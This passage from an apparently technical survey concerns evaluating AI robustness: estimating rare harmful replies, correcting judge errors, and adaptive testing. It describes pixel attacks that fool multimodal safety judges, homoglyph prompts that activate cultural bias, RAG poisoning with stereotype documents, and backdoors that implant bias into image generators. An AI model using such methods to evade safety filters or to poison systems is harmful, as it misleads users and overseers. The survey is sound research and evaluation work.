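Angell and colleagues reduce the cost of finding rare failures with importance sampling. They add a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which makes harmful replies more common, and sample from this unsafe version. Each harmful reply then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i\mid x)}{Q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

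*P* is the probability of reply *y*ᵢ under the original model, and *Q* is its probability under the unsafe version. *h* is 1 if the judge considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful reply counts as 0.001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.0001. Sampling from the original model would take about 10,000 replies on average to find one harmful reply.

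The estimates mostly agreed with those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the method requires access to the model's weights, and it can underestimate if the unsafe version seldom writes the kind of harmful reply that the original would give. Some estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check with 10,000 ordinary samples.

The wording of a request matters as much as the number of samples. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, not meant as attacks. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording. They also used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst case among the rest. Because they split the rewordings at random, nearly every request appeared in both parts, so the test is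 weaker evidence for how well the method predicts entirely new requests.

### How a judge's errors distort the count

A judge can flag a harmless output (a false alarm) or pass a harmful one (a miss). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard formula for the effect on a measured rate. In terms of failures, it is

$$m = p\,(1-b) + (1-p)\,a$$

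where *m* is the measured failure rate, *p* the true rate, *a* the false-alarm rate and *b* the miss rate. If 2% of outputs are harmful, and the judge has 5% false alarms and 10% misses, the measured rate is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067. The judge reports 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the outputs it flags are harmless.

Repeated sampling makes false alarms much more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 outputs from a perfectly safe model 99.4% of the time. Researchers need many samples to find rare failures, so they also need a judge with very few false alarms.

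Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction, which reduces to the one Seferis and colleagues use when both error rates are equal:

$$p=\frac{m-a}{1-a-b}$$

In the example, (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 recovers the true 2%. The correction depends on knowing *a* and *b*, which researchers estimate from outputs that people have also labelled. If they estimate the false-alarm rate *a* at 6% instead of 5%, the corrected failure rate falls to 0.8%, and if they estimate it at 4%, the corrected rate rises to 3.1%. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, estimating *a* from 100 harmless outputs leaves a margin of about 5 percentage points either way, which is too wide to measure a rate of 2%. With 2,000 outputs, the margin is about 1 point.

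Real judges can be worse than the one in this example. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for language models that accept audio, compares its judge's labels with human labels on 500 replies. The judge flagged as unsafe 43 of the 314 replies that people labelled safe (14%) and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones (2%). The measured failure rate was therefore 45%, while the true rate was 37%. If 2% of replies had been unsafe, the same judge would have reported about 15%.

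### Judges on attacked outputs

Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary harmful and harmless text, but attacks and defences can both change how a model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on outputs from five attack methods and four open models, with 6,642 human labels. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, although an earlier judge had flagged all of them. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.)

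On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better than chance. The first judge had already removed the outputs it classified as safe, including most plain refusals, so the test concentrated on difficult cases and doesn't show that judges are near chance in general. The test also provides almost no evidence of how many harmful outputs the first judge missed.

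In one comparison, an attack that makes thousands of attempts and keeps the one rated most harmful had the highest success rate before correcting for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The correction is rough. It multiplies the share of requests with any flagged output by the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful, which ignores that a request with ten flagged outputs is more likely to include a real failure than a request with one. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request before counting a success.

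Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. On outputs that all the other judges had got wrong, one judge was right only 17% of the time. On the rest, every judge was wrong, so a majority vote would have been wrong too.

Comparisons between two models can also be misleading if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose a second model also has a true failure rate of 2%, but the judge wrongly flags 8% of its harmless outputs because of their style. The measured rate is then 9.6%. Correcting it with the first model's false-alarm rate of 5% gives 5.5%, so two equally safe models appear to differ by a factor of almost three.

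Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's quality can depend on which model it is grading. In a test of factual accuracy, he measures that quality as *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Applying the same correction to both models on these questions could make the less accurate one appear better, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* separately for each model, with confidence intervals, before trusting a corrected comparison.

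Similar differences appear in safety tests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compares two common judges on 5.27 million outputs and reports biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. A new defence could therefore seem to work or fail only because it changed the model's style.

### Attacking the judge itself

A developer who wants a high leaderboard rank, or a user who wants a banned image to pass a safety check, has a reason to attack the judge directly. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that score an image's safety or its fit to a prompt. The attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 but cannot change the judge's instructions.

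The researchers tested eleven ways of getting a score, using two open models as judges. Some methods use the probability the judge assigns to "yes" on a single yes-or-no question, some combine its answers to many small questions, and others use a numerical rating from the judge. The researchers tested quality scoring on 750 generated images with their prompts, and safety scoring on 1,750 unsafe images from two collections.

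The attack runs PGD for 100 steps with two objectives. One makes the judge more likely to answer "yes" to simple questions about content the image should appear to have. The other moves the judge's internal activations towards those for images with high scores. The table gives average scores out of 100 for some of the methods. The safety scores are for 750 of the unsafe images, which a good judge should score low.

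| What the judge scored | Judge model | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to prompt, one yes-or-no question | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.0 | 98.6 |
| Fit to prompt, one yes-or-no question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.4 | 89.0 |
| Fit to prompt, numerical rating | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| Fit to prompt, numerical rating | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.0 | 93.2 |
| Safety, short instruction | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.1 | 80.3 |
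| Safety, short instruction | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.9 | 83.3 |
| Safety, detailed policy | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.3 | 77.2 |
| Safety, detailed policy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.2 | 54.9 |

Random noise changed the fit-to-prompt scores by less than one point. The small changes in LLaVA's safety scores are not evidence of robustness, because it already gave unsafe images high scores. The figures are averages, so they do not show how many individual images would have crossed a filter's pass mark.

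The attack transferred well to a larger model of the same family. Perturbations made on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the yes-or-no score of the 32-billion-parameter version from 79.2 to 90.6. Wang and colleagues also claim that the attack transfers to closed commercial models, but the gains on GPT-5 were 0.02 to 0.70 points, too small to be of much practical use.

### A filter is a classifier

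Many companies place a filter after a generator to block harmful outputs. The filter labels each output "allow" or "block", so it is a classifier and has a classifier's weaknesses. As with other classifiers, researchers can define a failure as a wrong label, measure the margin and even compute a robustness certificate.

For an image filter, the adversary may look for a small perturbation that changes "block" to "allow". With text, the change need not be small, as long as the harmful content remains. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of the outputs raised a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. Changes designed to fool the judges made some of them pass every harmful output.

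How much the adversary controls depends on where the filter sits. Someone who uploads a finished image to a website can choose every pixel, while someone who types a prompt into an image generator can influence the picture only through the generator, which makes an exact pixel pattern much harder to produce. The prompt writer can still try many prompts and samples until one passes. If a filter misses 10% of harmful outputs and its errors are independent, the probability that it passes at least one of 20 harmful outputs is 0.88.

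### When the filter and the judge make the same mistakes

A test is circular when the same model serves as both filter and judge. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, a filter with the error rates used earlier blocks 18 of them and misses 2. When the same model then judges the outputs that got through, it passes those 2 again, so the measured failure rate is zero. It would be zero however many harmful outputs the filter had missed.

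Using a different model as the judge only partly solves the problem. A judge that misses 10% of harmful outputs overall may miss most of those that got past the filter, because the same cases are difficult for both models. Eiras and colleagues point out that such judges are used both in benchmarks and for live filtering, so the overlap is likely to be common.

The same circularity can make an attack look stronger than it is. If an attack uses a judge's scores to choose its next attempt, it may learn to trigger false alarms, which the same judge will then count as successes. A fair test needs a judge that neither the attack nor the defence has used, and people need to check a sample of the outputs that passed as well as those that failed. This takes a lot of work. In the example, the filter lets through 933 outputs, and people would have to read most of them to find the 2 harmful ones.

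### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Adaptive evaluation means designing the attack for the particular defence under test. It follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows how it works. Classifier researchers adopted adaptive evaluation after many failures. Schwinn and colleagues report that later tests found flaws in most of the heuristic defences of the past decade, often using attack methods that already existed when the defences were published.

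Two adaptations broke many of those defences. If a defence transforms the input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many transformations, as AdvDM does over noise. If a defence masks the gradient with a step such as rounding, the attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation. Researchers also check that an attack improves with more computation, because one that does not may have a faulty search.

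Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that a fixed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Without a defence, their attack raised Qwen's yes-or-no score by 13.6 points. Randomly cropping the image reduced the gain to 4.5, so the defence seemed to remove two thirds of the effect. But when the researchers included such image changes in the search for the perturbation, the gain after cropping was 12.4. Cleaning the image with a diffusion model reduced the original attack's gain further, to 3.9, but the paper gives no result for an attack adapted to that defence, so its real strength is unknown.

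Adapting an attack to a language model's defences takes more human work than adapting one to a classifier's. According to Schwinn and colleagues, the established rules for testing classifiers are generally not enough for language models, although simple changes to existing attacks have already broken some defences that looked strong. Testers have no set routine that completes the search for a successful attack, so a report should describe what the attackers knew, how long they worked and what they tried.

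### Whether outside researchers can afford it

Repeated sampling is often affordable. Drawing 10,000 replies to each of 313 requests gives 3.13 million replies per model. At 200 tokens each and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost about $6,300 to generate, plus the expense of judging them. Beyer and colleagues found that one step of searching for a better attack prompt used 35 to 392 times as much computation as sampling one more reply. Their study generated over five billion tokens, but limited resources restricted it to models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

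Access is a harder problem than sampling for outside researchers. Importance sampling and gradient attacks need the model's weights, which companies with closed models do not publish. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting harmful requests to closed models for judging often led to account suspensions. Suspensions also bias a study if they end some tests early. An outside researcher can prepare an attack on an open model and test whether it transfers to a closed one, but a failed transfer is weak evidence that the closed model is robust.

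Universities can do thorough work on small open models, which is useful for testing methods. For the largest closed models, a credible adaptive evaluation probably requires the company to give outside testers deeper access, a fixed version of the model and permission to attack it.

### What the defence costs

A robustness result also needs a measure of lost quality. For image generators, the usual one is FID. A recognition network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and a program computes their mean μ and covariance Σ (how the numbers vary together) for the real images *r* and the generated images *g*:

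$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\,(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

If each image were described by a single number, FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose both sets have a mean of 5, but the real images have a standard deviation of 2 and the generated ones have a standard deviation of 1. FID is then 1, so it detects a loss of variety even when the means match. FID also tends to be higher when computed from fewer images, so a fair comparison uses the same number of images each time.

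FID takes no account of the prompts. If a defended model drew excellent cats when asked for dogs, and equally good dogs when asked for cats, FID would stay the same. Researchers therefore also measure faithfulness to the prompt. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. TIFA and DSG split the prompt into smaller questions. For "a red bicycle beside two dogs", the questions might be whether there is a bicycle, whether it is red, whether there are two dogs and whether they are beside it. Three correct answers out of four would give a score of 0.75. All three measures rely on models as judges, and Wang and colleagues raised the scores from each of them with small perturbations.

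For chatbots and filtered generators, the main drawback of a defence is needless refusals. Suppose 1,000 of a million outputs are harmful, and a filter again misses 10% of those and blocks 5% of harmless ones. It stops 900 harmful outputs and 49,950 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks are mistakes. A stricter pass mark would stop more of both. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* argues that researchers should always report safety and needless refusals together. Two defences are easiest to compare when both are set to refuse the same share of harmless requests, including harmless ones that resemble attacks. An average can still hide needless refusals that fall mainly on one group of users, so these need a separate measure.

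### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

1. What exactly counts as a failure, and may the attacker change anything in the prompt or only a limited part?
2. How many outputs did the testers draw per request, and did they use greedy decoding or the settings that real users get?
3. Does the rate refer to outputs or to requests with at least one failure? If the testers found no failures, what upper limit does the number of samples support?
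4. What are the judge's false-alarm and miss rates on outputs from this model under this attack, and how many human labels support them?
5. Is the claimed difference larger than the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, measured separately for each model or defence?
6. Did the attack, the defence or the filter use the same judge, or a closely related one?
7. Did the attackers know the defence and adapt to it, and did more effort make the attack stronger?
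8. What happened to image quality, faithfulness to the prompt and refusals of harmless requests at the same settings?
9. Can someone else repeat the test on the same version of the model?

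## Attacks that bring out a bias the model already has

In a bias activation attack, the adversary leaves the model unchanged and chooses inputs that bring out or strengthen a bias it already has. Unlike most of the attacks described so far, this one does not need a wrong output, such as a false label, a ruined picture or a forbidden reply. Every picture may be realistic and match its prompt, and the harm comes from which kinds of pictures become common.

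Image generators are biased even without an adversary. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which over 80% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of detainees showed dark-skinned people, although people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population. An adversary can strengthen such a bias or make it appear with prompts that would not normally produce it.

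No one can detect the change from a single picture. In the earlier doctors' portraits example, an altered prompt cut the share of women from half to one in ten. In a set of ten portraits, the chance of seeing at most one woman is about 1% with the normal prompt and 74% with the altered one. Someone who compared ten portraits would have good evidence of a shift, but a filter that checks each picture separately would pass them all.

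### One letter from another script

Unicode, the standard for storing text on computers, gives every character its own number, so the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A have different numbers even though they look identical. Characters that look alike are called homoglyphs. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced single letters in prompts with homoglyphs and gave the prompts to DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, two leading image generators of the time.

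The attacks mostly replaced letters in words that add little to the meaning with letters from other scripts. With ordinary letters, DALL-E 2 produced pictures of women from different cultural backgrounds for the prompt "A photo of an actress". When the "o" in "of" came from the Korean, Arabic or Oriya script (Oriya is used in eastern India), nearly all the pictures showed stereotypical features, clothing or jewellery from the matching culture. When the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" was Greek, the cities had traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four looked like Athens.

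These pictures all fit their prompts, so a user would have no reason to think anything was wrong with the actress. When the same trick changes an important word, it causes an ordinary error that a user would notice. Given "Big Ben in the rain" with a Cyrillic "B", DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without Big Ben.

To measure the shift, Struppek and colleagues compared each picture with a prompt that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town":

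$$\text{Relative Bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S(\tilde x_i,z_i)-S(x_i,z_i)}{S(x_i,z_i)}$$

Here *z* is the prompt that names the culture, *x* is a picture generated without the foreign letter, and *x̃* is one generated with it. *S* is a picture's similarity to *z*, measured with a CLIP model. If the similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the relative bias is 25%. The test used 30 prompts about subjects such as people, buildings, food and religion, with ten pictures per prompt. The starting noise was the same with and without the letter.

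On Stable Diffusion, the Greek letter mainly affected images of buildings, while the Korean and African letters strongly affected images of people. The Arabic letter affected all three groups of prompts, and the Cyrillic letter had a weaker effect. But this test inserted the foreign letter as an extra character between words, which a user would notice more easily than a replaced letter. The score also does not measure whether an image shows a stereotype of Greece or an accurate picture of it.

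### Where the association comes from

The main cause is the text encoder, which turns a prompt into the lists of numbers that guide the image generator. The researchers subtracted the encoder's numbers for a Latin "o" from its numbers for a Korean look-alike, then added the difference to the numbers for an ordinary English prompt. The pictures shifted towards Korean culture even though the prompt contained no Korean letter.

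They also tested whether the encoder placed letters from each script closer to words for the matching culture, such as "Athens" for Greek, than to words such as "USA" and "Berlin". The effect size, which can be at most about 2, is the difference between the two groups' average association with the letters, divided by the standard deviation of the associations over all the words.

| Script | Effect size, Stable Diffusion's encoder | Effect size, multilingual encoder |
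|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African letters | 1.07 | 0.40 |

All five effects were statistically significant in Stable Diffusion's encoder, and none were in an encoder trained on about a hundred languages. A likely explanation is that Greek letters appear mainly in captions about Greece when the training data is mostly English, but in captions on all kinds of subjects when the data is multilingual. The word lists were short, though, and the comparison covered only the encoders' numerical outputs, not pictures generated from them.

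The effect varies by model. The Vietnamese letter "ọ", which some African languages also use, produced Vietnamese features in DALL-E 2 and African ones in Stable Diffusion. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the shifts were generally smaller and the Cyrillic and African ones almost disappeared, but the Korean one seemed stronger. Long prompts and explicit details such as "blonde hair" could weaken or hide the effect.

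Whether the shift does harm depends partly on who causes it. Struppek and colleagues describe a malicious prompt-writing tool that inserts foreign letters without the user's knowledge, so that pictures of farmers, for example, always show dark-skinned people. But a user could type a letter from their own script to move the generator away from its usual Western faces and buildings.

### Swaps that work in only one direction

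A model's existing biases also affect which attacks succeed. In *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023) tried to make Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate one thing instead of another by adding words or word fragments, usually five, to the end of a prompt. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one noun and ran ten attacks on each. An attack succeeded if at least three of five pictures matched the target prompt. They checked the pictures using a model that handles images and text, and its results matched people's judgments on 86% of a sample of 200.

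The attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time overall, but the rate often depended heavily on the direction of the swap.

| Scene | Swap | Success | Success in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming in a lake | Horse to swan | 90% | 0% |
| Swimming in an aquarium | Fish to turtle | 90% | 0% |
| In the sky at sunset | Plane to hot-air balloon | 80% | 0% |
| Dancing in the rain | Human to robot | 60% | 0% |
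| Reading in a library | Man to woman | 70% | 50% |

To find out what the generator would draw by default, the researchers replaced the noun with a filler token that has no meaning. For "A ___ in an aquarium", Stable Diffusion strongly favoured a turtle, although most people would expect a fish. They then measured whether the attack's target was closer to this default than the original noun was:

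$$\Delta=d(e_{\text{target}},e_{\text{blank}})-d(e_{\text{original}},e_{\text{blank}})$$

Each *e* is the text encoder's output for one version of the prompt, and *d* is the distance between two outputs. The published formula appears to use cosine similarity, which would reverse the sign, but the results make sense only with a distance. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time on average when Δ was negative, meaning that the target was closer to the default, and 12% of the time when Δ was positive.

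The target must also be something the generator can draw. Shahgir and colleagues generated 64 pictures from each target prompt without an attack and called the target easy to draw if at least 90% of the pictures were correct. The table combines this measure with the default for both the hand-written pairs and 1,000 pairs made automatically from photo captions.

| Target easy to draw | Target closer to the default | Success, hand-written pairs | Success, automatic pairs |
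|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| Yes | No | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| No | Yes | 17.4% | 12.9% |
| No | No | 4.7% | 8.7% |

A developer could therefore use Δ to roughly estimate, without running an attack, which swaps will be easy. The estimate is rough because the correlation between Δ and success was moderate (−0.39). Bad examples, such as a pair in which both prompts were for zebras, may partly explain the weaker pattern in the automatic pairs.

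The researchers had also expected natural-sounding targets to be easier. They used a language model to score how plausible each sentence was, but the difference in plausibility had almost no correlation with success (0.05), so a person's idea of a likely scene is a poor guide to what the image generator is biased toward.

The added words often named the target or something close to it. The text that turned a dancing human into a robot included "robot", and the text that turned a fish into a turtle included "tortoise". The result is hard to call an error when the prompt mentions both things, so the experiment is weak evidence for a covert attack. It does show that the generator's bias helps determine which of two things named in a prompt appears in the picture. Most of the published examples involve animals and objects, so it is less clear how well the same measure would predict shifts in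 gender or ethnicity.

### Documents that support a stereotype

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the language model along with the question. An adversary who can add documents to the collection can influence the answers without changing the model.

In *Bias Amplification in RAG*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added documents that supported stereotypes in an academic tone and cited fictitious studies. They tested four language models on fill-in-the-blank questions about elderly and Asian people. Each question had a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated answer. The table gives the share of stereotypical answers.

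| Model | Age, before | Age, after | Race, before | Race, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 70% | 35% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 5% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 90% | 30% | 55% |

On another set of questions, where "can't be determined" was one of the options, the share of GPT-4o-mini's answers that fitted a gender stereotype rose from 33% to 80%.

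Each test seems to have had only about 20 questions, since every percentage in the table is a multiple of five. If so, Llama's age score rose from 4 stereotypical answers to 18, a change too large to put down to chance. GPT-4o-mini's race score rose from 7 to 10, which could easily be chance. The paper also reports that the attack multiplied Qwen's age bias by ten, but that probably means a rise from one stereotypical answer to ten. If Qwen had started with two, the same final score would have been a fivefold increase.

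The adversary also had more control than someone who can only upload documents. Wang and colleagues altered the numerical representations that the search compares, placed their documents first in the collection and changed how the system presented them to the model. The search then returned their documents for every question in the reported retrieval test. An outsider who could only edit a public web page might be much less successful.

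It is unclear how much of the effect comes from a bias the models already had. A model with no stereotypes might still give a stereotypical answer after reading several confident documents that support it. By one measure in the paper, GPT-4o-mini and Llama slightly favoured younger people before the attack and favoured older people after it. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the attack can control the direction of a bias, but it also suggests that the documents can introduce a new one. It would be useful to test equally persuasive documents for the opposite claim. If they changed the answers less, that would suggest the models were already biased.

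### An image-safety classifier that sorts faces

Classifiers can have hidden skews too. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) used an unmodified, publicly available classifier from the company Falcons.ai that labels images "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). For each task, they found a fixed overlay that altered parts of an image, for instance by changing the brightness or colour, and applied it to every face. They then read the safety labels as demographic ones, for example taking "nsfw" to mean "white" and "normal" to mean "black".

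They repeated each task with three separately made overlays and also combined the three results in a weighted vote.

| Task | Accuracy of the three overlays | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white | 73%, 84%, 86% | 87% |
| Aged up to 25, or older | 65%, 64%, 64% | 68% |
| Male or female | 66%, 66%, 64% | 69% |

The groups were the same size, so guessing would give 50%. The published counts add up to 500 faces per test, so a result of 65% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. The age and gender results are therefore better than chance, but not by enough to be of much use. The ethnicity result is stronger, though it covers only two of the five categories in the face collection.

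Cerreta and Costa describe this as a backdoor that an attacker activates instead of installing. They argue that biases are common in trained models, so the attacker only needs inputs that expose one. As possible evidence, they ran the ethnicity task 12 times and found that the overlay assigned "nsfw" to white faces every time. If both directions were equally likely, the chance of all 12 runs agreeing would be about 1 in 2,048. But the published formula for scoring overlays rewards labeling one group "normal" and the other "nsfw". If the runs used that formula with the groups in the same order, they would agree by design. Cerreta and Costa say only that the result deserves further investigation.

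### Bias or spare capacity

The paper's other experiment makes the explanation less certain. Cerreta and Costa used an overlay to make a network trained only on handwritten digits tell the letter A from the letter B. They counted the output "4" as A and "8" as B, and the network classified 96% of 2,000 letters correctly. As they acknowledge, the digit network has no demographic bias. It has learned to detect lines and loops, which also help to distinguish letters, and an A looks somewhat like a 4 and a B like an 8.

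A network can therefore do a second task because it has learned features that happen to be useful for that task. Earlier researchers showed this with adversarial reprogramming, using a single perturbation to make a classifier of everyday objects recognise digits. Cerreta and Costa argue that reprogramming uses a network's general capacity, while their attack uses its biases. The letter experiment fits their description of reprogramming better than their description of their own attack.

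The face results may have a similarly simple explanation. Suppose a safety classifier gives each image a score of 0.3 times the brightness of the face and labels it "nsfw" if the score is above 0.5. A light face with brightness 0.8 scores 0.24 and a dark face with brightness 0.4 scores 0.12, so the classifier labels both "normal". If an overlay adds 0.32 to every score, the light face scores 0.56 and the dark face 0.44, so the classifier labels only the light face "nsfw".

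Brightness would also explain why the attack did much better on ethnicity than on age or gender, which are harder to infer from a photograph's colours. Whether this counts as a bias depends partly on the definition. The scores differ between the groups, but in this example the difference affects no one until the attacker adds the overlay.

Some other comparisons would help separate these explanations. If a classifier trained on flowers could sort faces equally well, the result would have little to do with the safety task. If a simple rule about average brightness reached 86%, the network might add nothing beyond that rule. And if the safety classifier gave one group higher "nsfw" scores on ordinary photographs, that would be direct evidence of a bias relevant to its real use.

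The practical threat also seems limited. Finding an overlay took 7,000 labelled faces and up to 26 million queries, or about five hours on the researchers' own computer. An attacker with that many labelled faces could train an ordinary classifier instead. The attack would mainly appeal to someone who wanted to use another company's computers and let that company take the blame. It may also need more access than the paper claims, because the search used a map of the pixels that matter most to the classifier, and the cited method for making such maps normally requires the model's gradients.

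### Adding a bias the model did not have

Bias implantation adds a new skew by tampering with the training data or the model. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a dataset that included 400 poisoned images, which cost $12 to $18 to make. The skew appeared when a prompt contained two chosen words. For example, when the words were "president" and "writing", the poisoned model produced a bald president in a red tie 64.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the clean model.

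Huang and colleagues inserted a small module after the text encoder without changing the original network's parameters. The module shifted the encoder's output towards a negative mood, which appeared in people's expressions, poses or surroundings. A judge model rated the altered picture as more negative than a normal one in 80.2% of comparisons, against a baseline of 14.4% when both pictures were normal. The altered pictures matched their prompts as well as the normal ones did.

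An adversary has more choice when implanting a new bias than when activating one the model already has. Huang and colleagues point out that attacks made only with prompts depend on existing biases, so they cannot produce arbitrary ones. For example, no ordinary generator associates presidents who are writing with red ties strongly enough for a small change in the prompt to produce the ties reliably. Activation requires less access, however, because the adversary only needs to influence the input.

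Tampering with a model and changing its prompt can produce nearly the same change inside the model. Huang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the encoder's outputs for neutral and negative prompts, and their module adds an adjusted version of this difference to each new prompt. Struppek and colleagues added the difference between a Korean letter and a Latin one in the same way, and found that this had a similar effect to typing the Korean letter. A tampered model and an untouched one can therefore produce similarly skewed pictures.

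An implanted bias can also build on an existing one. In another test, Naseh and colleagues poisoned a model to make its pictures of Chinese people eating show old people. The clean model already did this 43.9% of the time, and poisoning raised the figure to 68.8%.

### Why checks for tampering miss activation

A tampered model differs from the version its developers intended. Let θ₀ be the parameters of a clean reference model and θ those of the model under test. After a successful implantation, there is at least one prompt *x* for which

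$$p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\neq p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$$

An investigator can look for such a prompt, search the training data for poisoned examples, or compare the model with a trusted copy of the original. Finding the prompt can be hard. If the trigger is a noun and a verb, a thousand of each make a million pairs to test, and each pair needs several pictures. But the tampering leaves a change that the comparison would reveal. If the tampering adds a module, as in Huang and colleagues' attack, the comparison has to cover the whole system.

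In an activation attack on an unmodified model, θ equals θ₀. The two models therefore have exactly the same distribution of outputs for every prompt, including the adversary's. The shift is between the user's intended prompt *x* and the altered prompt *x*′:

$$p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\neq p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x')$$

An investigator cannot detect this kind of attack by comparing the model with a clean copy, however many pictures they generate, because the two files are identical. The bias can come from training data that no adversary has tampered with, such as accurate captions about Athens that contain Greek letters.

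The retrieval attack is a partial exception. It leaves the language model unchanged, but the adversary adds documents to the collection, and an inspection of the whole system could find them. The other activation attacks also leave traces in what the adversary submits, such as a foreign letter or millions of similar queries. A check of the model alone would miss both the documents and these traces.

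A bias that comes from the ordinary training data will probably return if a new model is trained on the same data. If an attacker implanted the bias, developers can remove the poisoned examples before retraining.

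## What robustness means against bias activation

Bias activation skews the proportions among many outputs, so robustness against it requires more than keeping each output correct. A developer might want stability, where altering a prompt leaves the proportions almost unchanged; level, where the proportions stay within a limit for every allowed prompt; or parity, where prompts that name different groups get equivalent treatment. A model can meet any one of these criteria and fail the others.

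### Stability, level and parity

Let *q*(*x*) be the share of outputs for prompt *x* that have some attribute, such as the share of pictures that show a man. Let 𝒞(*x*) be the set of prompts the adversary may use in place of *x*, including *x* itself. A model is stable if

$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal C(x)}\;|q(x')-q(x)|\;\le\;\tau$$

where τ is the largest shift the developer accepts.

Suppose an image generator asked for "a doctor" shows men in 70 of 100 pictures, and in 95 of 100 after an attack. The measured shift is 25 points. Both numbers come from samples, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is

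$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{100}+\frac{0.95\times0.05}{100}}\;\approx\;0.10$$

or about 10 points either way. The true shift is probably between 15 and 35 points, so the model fails if τ is 10 points. With 20 pictures per prompt instead of 100, the margin would be 22 points, and the test could not settle the question.

A model that shows men in 95% of its pictures whatever the prompt has a shift of zero. It is perfectly stable, but it always produces the skew that the attacker wanted. The level criterion excludes this model by comparing each share with a target *q*\*:

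$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal C(x)}\;|q(x')-q^*|\;\le\;\kappa$$

With a target of 50% and a limit κ of 25 points, a normal share of 70% passes and one of 95% fails. A model can also pass on level but fail on stability. If an attack moves the share from 30% to 70%, both values are within 25 points of the target, but the share has shifted by 40 points.

A model that shifts little under attack stays close to the target only if it starts near it. Its distance from the target under attack is at most its distance without an attack plus the largest shift. For example, a model that starts at 70% and never shifts by more than 10 points stays within 30 points of a 50% target.

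Parity applies to prompts that name a group, such as a request for career advice from a man or a woman. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, compare the parts of a reply that matter for the task, including its advice, its assumptions and its tone. Different names and pronouns are allowed. If *H* stands for those parts, and *x*′ with subscript *g* is an allowed prompt that names group *g*, parity requires

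$$D\big(p(H\mid x'_g),\;p(H\mid x'_{g'})\big)\;\le\;\rho$$

for every pair of groups *g* and *g*′, where *D* measures the difference between two distributions and ρ is the largest acceptable difference. A chatbot that an attacker has made equally rude to everyone still passes. And a generator asked for "a doctor" cannot fail, because the prompt names no group.

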